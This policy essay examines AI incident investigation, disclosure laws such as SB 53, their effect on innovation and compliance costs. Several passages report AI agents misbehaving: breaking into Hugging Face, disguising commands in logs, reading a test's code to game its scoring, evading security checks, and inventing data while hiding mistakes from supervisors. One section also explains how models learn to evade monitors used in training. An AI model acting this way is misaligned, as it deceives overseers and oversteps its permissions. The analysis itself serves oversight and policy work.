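Incident reports help prevent further incidents only if someone works out what went wrong and others change what they do. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or write rules. Wei and Heim think this makes its investigations more collaborative. The board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and they have a reason to because they gain access to information about the accident. American law also bars the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still prove their case in other ways.

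AI has no equivalent. Hochberg finds no body with both the access and the authority to receive reports on all types of incident from every developer. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models, but its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This raised concerns about the centre's independence. An investigator under political direction might be slow to criticise a company that the government favours, or the government's own policies.

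Investigators also need records. Aircraft carry recorders that are built to survive a crash and that the aircraft cannot edit, but AI agents may be able to change their own records. Hochberg reports that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its monitors read. Developers can reduce this risk by storing copies of the records where agents cannot reach them.

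Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of who approved a change, which safeguards the company thought it had, and how staff were supposed to pass on a warning. With only technical logs, an investigator could reconstruct every command in the attack on Hugging Face and still not learn why earlier alerts had failed to stop the test. Keeping more data reduces customers' privacy, because the logs may contain what they typed.

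AI investigators have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can run the same model again. If a model misbehaves once in every 500 attempts on average, 2,000 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Investigators need the exact version of the model, its tools and any messages it received from other agents. The result may still mislead them, because language models often recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

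The findings then have to reach people who can use them. NASA's system issued 116 alerts to operators of private and business aircraft in about 18 months from January 2011. For AI, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would sort reports by severity and send them to specialist groups on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Each group would have a plan ready, which might include isolating a network or withdrawing access to a model. The groups would be independent of the developers, but some of the developers' technical staff would take turns as members and stand aside from cases involving their employer.

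Publishing everything would be riskier in AI than in aviation, because an account of a software flaw can help an attacker in a way that a report of bad weather cannot. Hochberg therefore recommends delaying publication, as is already common for software flaws. Reports should also leave out details about monitors that could help a model avoid them. During the attack in July, OpenAI's agents read the test's research paper and code to work out how the test would score them.

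In aviation, the Transportation Department must also respond to the safety board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal to act. SB 53 has no similar step. Hochberg proposes that incident reports include how long the developer took to detect the problem, which fix it applied, whether the fix punished the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed that the fix had worked.

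That monitor must not be used in training, or the model may learn to evade it too. Suppose a model still cheats covertly in 10 per cent of its tasks after a fix. The monitor used in training catches a tenth of that cheating and flags 1 per cent of tasks, so the problem looks almost solved. An independent monitor that catches six-tenths of the cheating flags 6 per cent. If both monitors are equally good at detecting open cheating and neither raises false alarms, the gap is evidence that the model is still cheating covertly. If both flag the same share of tasks, the cheating may have stopped, or both monitors may be missing it.

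## Whether disclosure duties slow or speed innovation

Critics of disclosure duties expect the work of reporting and the loss of secrets to slow AI development, while supporters expect shared knowledge and greater trust to speed it up. Both effects can occur at once and can affect different companies.

### Costs to one firm and gains to others

Disclosure duties most obviously slow innovation by taking up staff time, as when an engineer spends a week documenting a safety test instead of improving the model. Disclosure can also reduce the reward for a discovery. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a better training method that would earn it an extra $10 million a month until rivals caught up. A six-month lead would bring in $60 million and make the research worthwhile, but if a published report let rivals catch up in three months, the developer would lose $20 million.

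Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may also make a developer postpone a release or drop an experiment. That slows development, but it is not always a loss, because one purpose of these laws is to make developers hesitate before releasing something dangerous.

Disclosure can speed up development when other companies build on a published method or abandon an approach that has failed elsewhere. It may also increase trust. A hospital may buy a model sooner if it can read how the developer tested it, and investors may charge lower interest on loans to a company whose risks they understand.

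Much of the benefit of disclosure goes to companies other than the one disclosing, so a study of individual firms can find that disclosure harms innovation when a study of the whole industry finds no harm. Suppose nine small firms each spend $10 million a year on research and one large firm spends $110 million. After a disclosure law, each small firm cuts its spending by $2 million, and the large firm, which has learned from their reports, spends $18 million more. The industry still spends $200 million, but the average percentage change across the ten firms is a fall of about 16 per cent.

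### Company accounts in Europe

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) found a similar pattern in real data. EU rules require limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, including their profits and a discussion of strategy and research. Each country can let smaller private firms publish only a shortened balance sheet, and countries set different size limits. A firm may therefore have to reveal its profits in one country while a firm of the same size in another does not.

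Breuer and colleagues calculated what share of firms in each industry would have to report under each country's limits if every country had the same mix of firm sizes. That share depends only on the limits and on how large firms in the industry typically are. They didn't simply compare firms above and below the limits because larger firms differ from smaller ones in many other ways, which would make the comparison misleading. They then compared the share with innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018, using a survey in which firms confidentially tell statisticians about new or improved products and processes.

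Requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5 per cent fall in the share of firms that innovated, for example from 40 to 38 per cent. The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few mostly larger firms spent more. Firms that had to report innovated less, and other firms benefited from the information they disclosed.

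The results suggest that proprietary costs caused much of the loss. Profit margins fell, and so did sales of products new to the market. Firms developed fewer innovations of their own but did not imitate less. Breuer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 48 per cent of private European firms said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts. Reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, which supports the argument about investors' trust, but the gain was too small to make up for the loss of secrecy.

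A second test came from Germany, where only 5 to 10 per cent of firms obeyed the reporting rules until the government began to enforce them with rising fines in 2007. Compliance then rose above 90 per cent, and more than 900,000 firms' accounts became public for the first time. Using data on over 20,000 firms from 2002 to 2013, Breuer and colleagues compared local markets where the reform affected many firms with markets where it affected few. This time total spending on innovation fell as well. The decline came mainly from niche markets with only one or two firms, where firms had profits to hide and few neighbours to learn from.

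The study cannot show whether society gained or lost, because it leaves out benefits to firms in other industries and countries. Its main measure also counts minor improvements as innovations. The shift towards large firms may partly reflect the design of the rules, since the largest firms had to publish their accounts everywhere and requirements varied only for smaller ones.

### Patents published sooner

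Unlike accounts, which show where a company makes money, patents reveal how its inventions work. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. From 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing, unless the inventor gave up patent protection abroad. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, warning that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of inventions.

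*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested that warning with 316,563 American patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Since the 1970s, that office had published applications after 18 months. Because the twins described the same invention, differences in invention quality could not explain the results.

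After the law changed, later patents cited the American twins 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, and the first citations came sooner. Very similar patents became less alike and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer inventors were duplicating each other's work. The effect on citations was largest in industries where more inventors had opted out of early publication, so the law did most to spread knowledge among firms that valued secrecy.

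Companies whose patents came out about 16 months sooner than other companies' also raised their research spending by 4 per cent. Hegde and colleagues estimate that the government would have had to raise its research tax credit by at least six percentage points to achieve the same increase.

But *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) found that the same law reduced research spending. It compared firms whose applications had typically stayed secret for more than 18 months with other firms, over five years before and after the change. Research spending relative to firm size fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the first group compared with the second. The largest quarter of firms did not cut back, and they gained market share while smaller firms lost it.

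The contradiction may come partly from how the two studies measured exposure to the law. Hegde and colleagues used how slowly the patent office handled each field of technology, while Valentine used each firm's record of secrecy, which also depends on how the firm chose to file its patents. Valentine checked for this by matching similar firms and by using European firms as a comparison group, and reached the same conclusion. Excluding the technology companies most exposed to the dot-com crash did not change it either.

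*The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) helps explain how one law could have both effects by separating what a firm reveals from what it learns. Innovation rose at firms whose rivals had to reveal more and fell at firms whose own information reached competitors. Most firms experienced both to some degree, so the average result depends on which firms a study includes and how it measures their exposure.

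The benefits also depend on how informative the disclosures are. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compares patents handled by American examiners who insist on clear descriptions with patents handled by more lenient ones. Inventors do not choose their examiner, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Patents from lenient examiners had poorer descriptions and led to significantly less follow-on innovation.

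Firms may deliberately make their disclosures unclear. Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, analysed the text of patents and found that firms with high proprietary costs reworded them after the 1999 law to obscure information that competitors could exploit. The companies with the most valuable knowledge may therefore disclose it least clearly.

Disclosure can also attract investors a company doesn't want. According to IESE Insight's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd*, earlier publication of patents drew in short-term speculators and reduced stability. An AI developer that needs investors to wait years for a return might not welcome them.

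### Learning from a rival's failed drug trial

Safety and incident reports often describe failures, while patents describe inventions that their owners consider worth protecting. Research on how companies respond to their rivals' failures may therefore be a closer guide than patent research to how these reports affect innovation.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed every clinical drug project from 1997 to 2014, focusing on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe. News that a rival's drug has failed can give a company a reason to continue, because more of the market is left to the survivors, but also a reason to stop, because the failure may show that the underlying science is wrong.

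Companies became 23 per cent more likely to end their own drug project after another company's drug based on the same technology failed, and more than twice as likely if that drug also treated the same disease. If the failed drug treated the same disease but used a different technology, its failure had no effect on average.

Krieger roughly estimated that, without this learning, companies would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters (one project running for three months), an increase of 3.7 per cent. By this estimate, the learning freed more than two billion dollars for other research. Some of that sum may not have been a saving, because some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

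Two drugs with the same flaw might also fail at about the same time even if neither company had heard about the other's failure. Krieger looked at projects that were less likely to have been failing already and still found that firms responded to rivals' news. But the study measures how firms used public news of failures, not the effect of a law requiring them to publish it. It can show how useful such news is to rivals, but not whether companies would run fewer trials if they had to reveal more about them.

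AI developers also learn from each other's failures. For example, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. The saving could be larger than in medicine if a failed AI method is as easy to recognise as a failed drug, but smaller if companies describe their failures too vaguely for others to tell whether they are using the same method.

### French labour law and European privacy law

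Two other studies often cited in arguments about regulation and innovation measure the effects of duties much heavier than disclosure. In France, for example, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their exports rose, these firms also responded with less innovation than others, apparently because growth would have taken them over the limit. Aghion and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The loss was confined to small improvements,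 because a firm that was going to cross the limit anyway had reason to aim for a large success.

That figure cannot be used to estimate the effect of disclosure laws, because the French rules create permanent costs and give workers new powers. But the study shows that firms may change their behaviour to stay below a legal threshold. An AI developer could in principle keep its revenue below $500 million to avoid some reports, but it would give up a lot of money by doing so.

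The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and restricts how companies use it, including for advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. When the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2 per cent.

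They attributed the fall to the law, but a response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google's removal of outdated and poor-quality apps caused much of it. The decline began more than a month before the law took effect, and Apple's store, which European users also relied on, had no similar drop. App downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 per cent over the year.

The law probably had some effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. But the law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was based, which made it hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Even a precise estimate of its effect would mostly reflect its limits on using data, which AI disclosure laws do not impose.

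### AI models that reach Europe late

The most direct evidence on frontier AI comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which compares release dates across regions. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven per cent, or about 41 models, reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. The paper uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

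*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that privacy law accounted for most of the delays that had a regulatory cause, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed models during the period. In the United Kingdom, which has a similar privacy law but no AI Act, 7 per cent of releases were late or missing. The gap between the two regions is about 15 models, too few to show by itself which European rule was responsible.

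Some coverage overstated the finding. Euronews (2026) wrote that data protection rules had delayed or blocked 11 per cent of releases, but that figure covers delays of every kind.

The study also provides little evidence about how the AI Act will work once officials enforce it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company might have treated a missing document as a minor problem in March 2026 but postponed a release over it in September, once fines were possible.

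Comparing regions also misses any delay that affects them all. If a developer holds back a model everywhere for two weeks to finish its European paperwork, the model reaches Paris and New York on the same day, and GovAI's method would record no delay. The method also cannot measure the effect of SB 53, because a report that delays a release in California will usually delay it in Europe too.

Companies' explanations also need checking. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no launch date. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, which is meant to keep digital markets fair and can affect how a product works.

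Apple had an interest in blaming the Digital Markets Act for the delay of its AI product in Europe, because it was arguing with regulators about that law. *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (Markeviciute, 2026) noted that the delay had turned a specialist debate into a consumer issue, which may help Apple put pressure on the Commission. Even if Apple's account is right, the case shows that a competition rule can keep an AI product out of Europe, and is not evidence about the effect of publishing a safety report.

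Developers sometimes restrict access to a model voluntarily. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to selected companies including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, describes the period before such abilities become widely available as a chance for defenders to prepare. Someone counting public releases might record this restriction as slower innovation, although its purpose was to reduce the danger.

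A filing duty might also change how a company releases a model, even if it does not delay the release. In October 2026, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its new model, Muse Wonder. How Meta files in Europe would depend on that choice (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If one option required much less documentation, a company might choose it for that reason, and the effect would not show up in release dates.

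### Development since SB 53

AI has continued to improve quickly under the new laws. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described striking advances, from mathematics to coding, in the year since SB 53 passed. METR also found faster progress at Anthropic. This is good evidence against the claim that disclosure duties would halt development, though development might have been faster without them.

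Suppose a developer releases a major model every 120 days. Better AI tools then cut 30 days from the work, and new disclosure duties add 14, so the developer now releases a model every 104 days. The duties delay each release by two weeks, but an observer who looked only at the dates would conclude that they had done no harm or had even helped.

To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare covered developers with similar ones that the law does not cover. There are few of these, which also makes the law's effect on safety hard to measure, and the New York and Illinois laws will mostly add similar duties for the same companies. Developers below the revenue threshold have less money and fewer chips. Chinese developers face different laws and American restrictions on the chips they can buy. If either group fell behind or caught up after January 2026, SB 53 would be only one of several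 possible reasons.

The small number of releases also makes delays hard to measure. Suppose eight developers each release four models a year, and the time between releases typically varies by about 60 days. The average interval could easily differ by 15 days from one year to the next by chance alone, so a real two-week delay would be almost impossible to detect.

Investment figures have the same weakness. Investors respond to interest rates, new abilities, chip supplies and expected profits as well as to regulation, so a rise or fall in investment in 2026 would not show whether disclosure had encouraged or deterred them. A better test would compare how the share prices of covered and uncovered companies moved when legislators unexpectedly changed SB 53. But several of the main developers were private companies when the bill passed, and the effect on a company as large as Google would probably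 be too small to detect.

### Industry warnings and advocates' claims

Companies that oppose disclosure often say it would give away their secrets, and the European and American studies show that it can. But Breuer and colleagues note that a firm can also use this argument to hide other reasons for avoiding scrutiny. A developer that objects to publishing a safety test should be able to explain, at least to a regulator in confidence, what a rival would learn from it.

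The Nobel laureates' warning about patents was partly right. Hegde and colleagues found that American patenting rose by 6.2 per cent after the change, which contradicts the prediction of fewer inventions. But the laureates had worried especially about small inventors, and Valentine's results suggest that smaller firms did suffer.

Surveys by trade groups are weaker evidence. The App Association, which represents app developers, reports that 44 per cent of American developers had launch delays linked to regulation, while 54 per cent had none. It calls regulation a "speed bump" in the United States and a "brake" in Europe and Britain. The survey covers all kinds of regulation and relies on developers' own views of what caused a delay. Most of the developers are small businesses that build products on other companies' platforms, so their answers are little guide to the cost of a model report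 for Google or OpenAI.

Frontier developers have been less hostile to disclosure than these warnings suggest. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI later asked for it to be strengthened, which suggests that both companies expected to be able to afford compliance. But large companies may also favour rules that are harder for smaller competitors to follow, and OpenAI made its request a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The two companies' support therefore does not show that the duties are cheap for every developer.

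Advocates' claims need the same care. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts and building codes, which show that industries can survive regulation, but not whether they would have grown faster or slower without it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect SB 53 to produce useful evidence. That evidence might help innovation in the long run, for example by sparing developers a badly designed ban, but nobody can test this until legislators have used it.

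Supporters could also read too much into the patent studies. If the government grants a patent, an inventor who published the application can stop others from using the invention and claim royalties from those who used it between publication and the grant. A developer that publishes a safety method gets no such rights, so its proprietary cost could be higher than the patent studies imply.

### What carries over to frontier AI

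AI safety documents usually reveal less about a company's technology or profits than patents and accounts do, since a developer does not have to explain how it trained the model. Disclosure should therefore harm the developer less, and help its rivals less, than it did in the older studies. If companies fill the documents with vague phrases, as some have, the industry pays for the paperwork while rivals learn almost nothing.

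The duties also fall on different firms. In Europe, the variation in reporting rules affected mainly smaller companies, and larger ones gained. SB 53 places its fuller duties on the largest developers, so smaller ones can read their rivals' frameworks and risk summaries without publishing as much themselves. That could spread knowledge more evenly. But a small developer needs the staff and computing power to apply a rival's method, and the European results suggest that large firms are better at using what others disclose.

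The small number of frontier AI developers makes the effect of disclosure on innovation harder to predict. In Germany, innovation fell most in markets with only one or two firms. Frontier AI has more firms than that, and they compete worldwide, so each can learn from several others. But one developer may know much more than the rest about a particular method. It would then lose more by publishing than it would gain by learning from its rivals, as a German firm did when it dominated a niche market.

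The faster rivals can catch up on their own, the less a developer loses by disclosing early. CEPS puts the gap between a new frontier ability and an open-source equivalent at about six months. If rivals would have caught up in that time, a developer that discloses early can lose at most six months of its lead. Publishing after 18 months, as patent offices do, would protect almost all of that lead, but most of the information would be out of date. A model report comes out with the model, while rivals can still use what it contains, so the potential benefits and losses are both larger than with delayed publication.

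Information about failures may stay useful for longer than information about successful methods. A training technique can become obsolete within months, but a company may keep making the same mistake for years if its staff do not know about it. OpenAI's account of how its agents passed messages and evaded security checks could help another developer protect a quite different model. It also reveals little about how to build a more capable one, so a developer that shares this kind of information should lose fairly little of its competitive advantage.

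National security complicates the calculation most. Economists usually see a benefit when another firm builds on disclosed knowledge, and the patent studies treat every later citation as a sign that knowledge has spread. A government may see a disclosure as a loss if the reader works for a hostile state or wants to attack a hospital. Breuer and colleagues also caution that innovation and public welfare do not always go together. A detailed description of how to make a model better at hacking might speed up innovation everywhere and still leave people less safe. An equally detailed account of how to contain such a model would mainly help those trying to prevent an attack.

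## What compliance costs and how rules can lower the burden

A developer that has to disclose safety information must pay people to collect it and write it down, which is an administrative cost. A substantive cost arises when a rule makes a company change a product, for example by adding a safeguard. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) adds opportunity cost, which is what the same staff and money would have earned on other work.

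The cost of complying with SB 53 includes only work that a company would not otherwise have done. The largest developers were already testing their models and publishing system cards before the law, so their cost is the extra time they now spend on those documents, plus any new tests, filings and legal advice.

### What the official estimates count

In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 federal proposal on training runs and computing clusters, which never took effect, would require a combined 5,000 hours a year from all affected companies. That is about the work of two and a half full-time employees. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, so by the bureau's estimate, a year of filings from the whole industry would take less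 time than five such assessments.

This estimate covers paperwork but not the cost of running safety tests. The notice does not break down the hours, and the bureau had an incentive to estimate low because it was justifying its own rule.

In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency estimated that its proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure would cost industry $1.4 billion over eleven years, or roughly $400 a year for each of about 316,000 organisations. It expected the government to spend another $1.2 billion. The largest cost to industry would be reading the rule to find out what it required, followed by keeping records and then filing reports. This suggests that writing a rule clearly can save companies more than shortening the reporting form.

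Opponents of regulation can point to much larger figures. O'Keefe and Frazier cite California's estimate that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its consumer privacy law. They also cite an estimate of $61 billion for compliance with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada, from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Both sets of rules cover far more companies than the AI laws do, and require them to change how they handle data or check customers. A 2022 working paper by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang, also cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, may offer a better comparison. It estimates that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on all regulation-related tasks.

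### The same filing at a large and a small developer

At $200 an hour, the bureau's 5,000 hours would cost $1 million a year. Each company would pay about $67,000 if 15 shared the work equally, or $200,000 if only five did. The table compares these amounts with the research budgets of two imaginary developers, and adds a case in which each company also runs $5 million of new tests because of the law.

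| Annual cost per company | Share of a $5 billion research budget | Share of a $20 million research budget |
|---|---|---|
| $67,000 (filing, 15 companies) | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| $200,000 (filing, five companies) | 0.004% | 1% |
| $5.2 million (filing and new tests) | 0.1% | 26% |

Even the highest figure is small for the large developer. The small developer could afford the filings but not the tests. Writing a report takes about as long at a company with 100 employees as at one with 10,000, so the same duty for everyone would take up a share of the smaller budget 250 times as large.

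These sums leave out the risk of lawsuits, the competitive harm from revealing information, and the time of the few senior researchers who understand the tests. A leading scientist's time may be worth much more than $200 an hour to a company racing its rivals.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make much compliance work cheap. They expect future systems to be able to test other models, watch for incidents, fill in transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Tasks that need a physical presence, such as guarding a data centre, would still need people. The two say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive.

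One proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools could do most of the work of complying with it. Legislators could pass a demanding rule now without imposing today's compliance costs. This would help start-ups most, because they find fixed costs hardest to bear.

How much time AI saves depends on how much checking people still have to do. If a report takes people 1,000 hours, and AI does 80 per cent of the work but people need 150 hours to check it, they spend 350 hours in total. The checking has to be thorough, because OpenAI's disclosures describe agents that invented data and hid mistakes from their supervisors. A company would be unwise to let such an agent write the only account of an incident that it or a copy of it had caused.

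If documents take less work to write, companies could also submit longer ones rather than better ones, leaving officials with more to read. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate their side of the work too. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that nobody knows when these savings will arrive, so legislators face difficult trade-offs in the meantime.

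An automatability trigger suits routine documents, such as summaries of training data, better than reports on a frontier model's hacking skills. Delaying the routine documents by a year or two would do little harm. But a system able to assess a frontier model's hacking skills without help would probably have considerable hacking skills itself. If the duty to report on such skills took effect only once such a system existed, the reports would start after the danger had arrived.

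### Where to draw the line

A threshold removes the whole burden from every company below it, so it saves more than any other design choice. It also removes all the information those companies would have supplied. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

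Computing power is a convenient test for deciding which developers to regulate because they can measure it during training and high levels are expensive to reach. Training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, so any company that trained at that scale could afford a compliance team. But computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost $25 million in 2028 and about $6 million in 2033. By then, a fixed threshold would cover companies that legislators never meant to regulate.

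California's vetoed SB 1047 guarded against this with a double test, covering a model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 instead uses revenue to decide which developers owe the fuller duties. Other proposals would look at how much a company spends on AI research or computing. Four imaginary developers show how the results differ:

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Also over $500 million revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Over $1 billion research spending |
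|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, large model and sales | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up, $200 million training run, no sales yet | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| University group in 2030, $20 million training run just over the line | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small developer, highly efficient model below the line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

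The most worrying gap in the revenue test is that it misses start-ups with a lot of funding but little revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and California would not require it to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments.

None of the four tests covers small, efficient models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that the federal proposal's computing threshold might miss capable models while burdening open-source projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that critics had said much the same of SB 1047. The problem has grown because reasoning models can become more capable without a larger training run, by using more computing power on each answer. European law lets the Commission designate a model below the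 threshold for the fuller duties if its capabilities match those of models above it. This preserves more of the information that disclosure provides, but a small developer can no longer be sure from its computing records alone that the fuller duties do not apply.

A company might also deliberately stay below a threshold, as French firms do at 50 employees. The incentive depends on the cost of the duties and the company's profit margin. If full compliance costs $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs $25 million of extra sales to pay for compliance. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, avoidance would therefore make sense only for a company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $525 million in revenue. Few frontier developers will be in that range, and those that are will probably outgrow it within months.

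Avoiding the computing threshold could be easier. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and let the model spend longer on each answer instead. It would then have no duty to publish or to report incidents, so officials would get no information about the model.

### Reused documents and shared forms

Accepting documents that a company has already written saves time and sacrifices little information, provided they contain what the law requires. California accepts an existing system card on that condition. The 2024 federal proposal would have excused companies from repeating what they had told the government in a survey that January, and let a company with nothing new to report send a short notice instead of a full report. Even a company that had stopped doing anything reportable would have had to send these notices for seven consecutive quarters.

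A notice of no change is weaker evidence than it seems that a company's earlier answers are still correct, because an employee may tick the box without rereading them. An employee who fills in a full return has to look at each answer again and may spot something out of date. A regulator could ask for the short notice three times a year and the full return once.

A single form accepted by several authorities also cuts duplicated work. If a company has to report a breach in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, it might spend 40 hours establishing the facts and 15 hours fitting them to each authority's form, for a total of 100. With a common form, it would need 55 hours for the facts and the form, and perhaps two more for each of the other three authorities, or 61 in all. During an attack, the people who would otherwise spend those 39 hours on forms may be the ones best able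 to stop it.

The three states could agree on a common form fairly easily, since their laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Agreement with Europe would be harder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. A form limited to the questions everyone asks would leave out the chain of events and root cause that Europe asks for, while a form with every question would turn California's short statement into a long report. A set of shared questions with a page of local ones would largely avoid both problems.

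States could also share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that financial regulators already have a platform that could carry confidential AI reports between states. New York's AI office belongs to the state's financial regulator, so it would be a natural place to start. A company could then file once, and a small state could read reports that it lacked the staff to collect. However, more people would have access to sensitive files, and any of them could leak the contents or lose a password.

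### Staged questions, redactions and fees

Under the 2024 federal proposal, a company would first have sent a brief email about a planned training run and given detailed answers later. It would have had 14 days to finish an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a request for clarification. Companies would have done the detailed work only when officials had questions, and officials could have changed those questions as the technology changed.

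The weakness of staged reporting is that, beyond the company's short first notice, officials learn only what they think to ask about. A long standard form may prompt a company to mention a problem that no official had imagined. Staged reporting is therefore a safe way to save companies time only if the office has staff who know what to ask.

Redaction lowers the proprietary cost of disclosure but raises the administrative cost, because someone has to go through each document, justify the cuts and keep both versions. It can also remove a lot of useful information, as METR's report on Anthropic showed. A law could limit that loss by making redactions expire. A training method that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the full text then would still let researchers check whether the developer's original claims were sound. Material that could help someone build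 a weapon would have to stay secret for longer.

Fees determine who bears the burden but do not reduce the total. If New York's developer-funded office cost $6 million a year and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $750,000, nearly four times the $200,000 filing cost in the earlier example. A fee proportional to revenue would be easier on a company that had just crossed the threshold.

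An annual charge is better than a fee for each incident report, which would discourage companies from reporting. The annual charge leaves the regulator dependent on the industry's money, but developers cannot withhold payment without losing the right to operate in the state.

### Review dates

AI changes quickly, so its rules need regular correction, and a set review date makes legislators less likely to forget them. A review is a chance to raise a threshold that has begun to cover ordinary models, drop a question whose answers nobody uses, or add a type of incident the law missed. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department update the technical thresholds without a new law. California reviews its definitions every year, but the review can only produce recommendations to the legislature.

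When disclosure rules change often, companies must read each new version, which was the most expensive part of complying with the cyberattack rule, and researchers can no longer compare one year's reports with the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much changing the questions can obscure such comparisons. Officials could preserve some comparability by keeping a small set of questions fixed while they revise the rest.

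Critics can also use a review to weaken a rule that is working, by treating a low number of reports as proof that the duty is useless.

### Following a federal rule instead of a state one

The state laws already contain a way to avoid duplicate work if the federal government acts. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duty as long as it meets that standard, and failing to meet it violates state law.

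California and New York let developers comply with a federal requirement in place of the state one only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and audits. In California and New York, a developer would still have to publish its framework under state law even if a federal agency required an almost identical one.

Both binding rules and nonbinding guidance can qualify as equivalent. If California decided that the voluntary practices three federal agencies published in October 2026 were equivalent, a developer that chose to follow them could face a state penalty for violating them, even though no federal official can enforce them. The state might well decide that they are not equivalent, because the practices don't require reporting.

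This kind of recognition saves paperwork while leaving states in control, since their officials decide which federal rules qualify. Morrison Foerster suggests it may also protect the state laws in court. Judges sometimes hold that a federal law displaces a state one even though Congress did not say so, usually because companies cannot comply with both or because the state law obstructs the federal one. They have less reason to do so when the state accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

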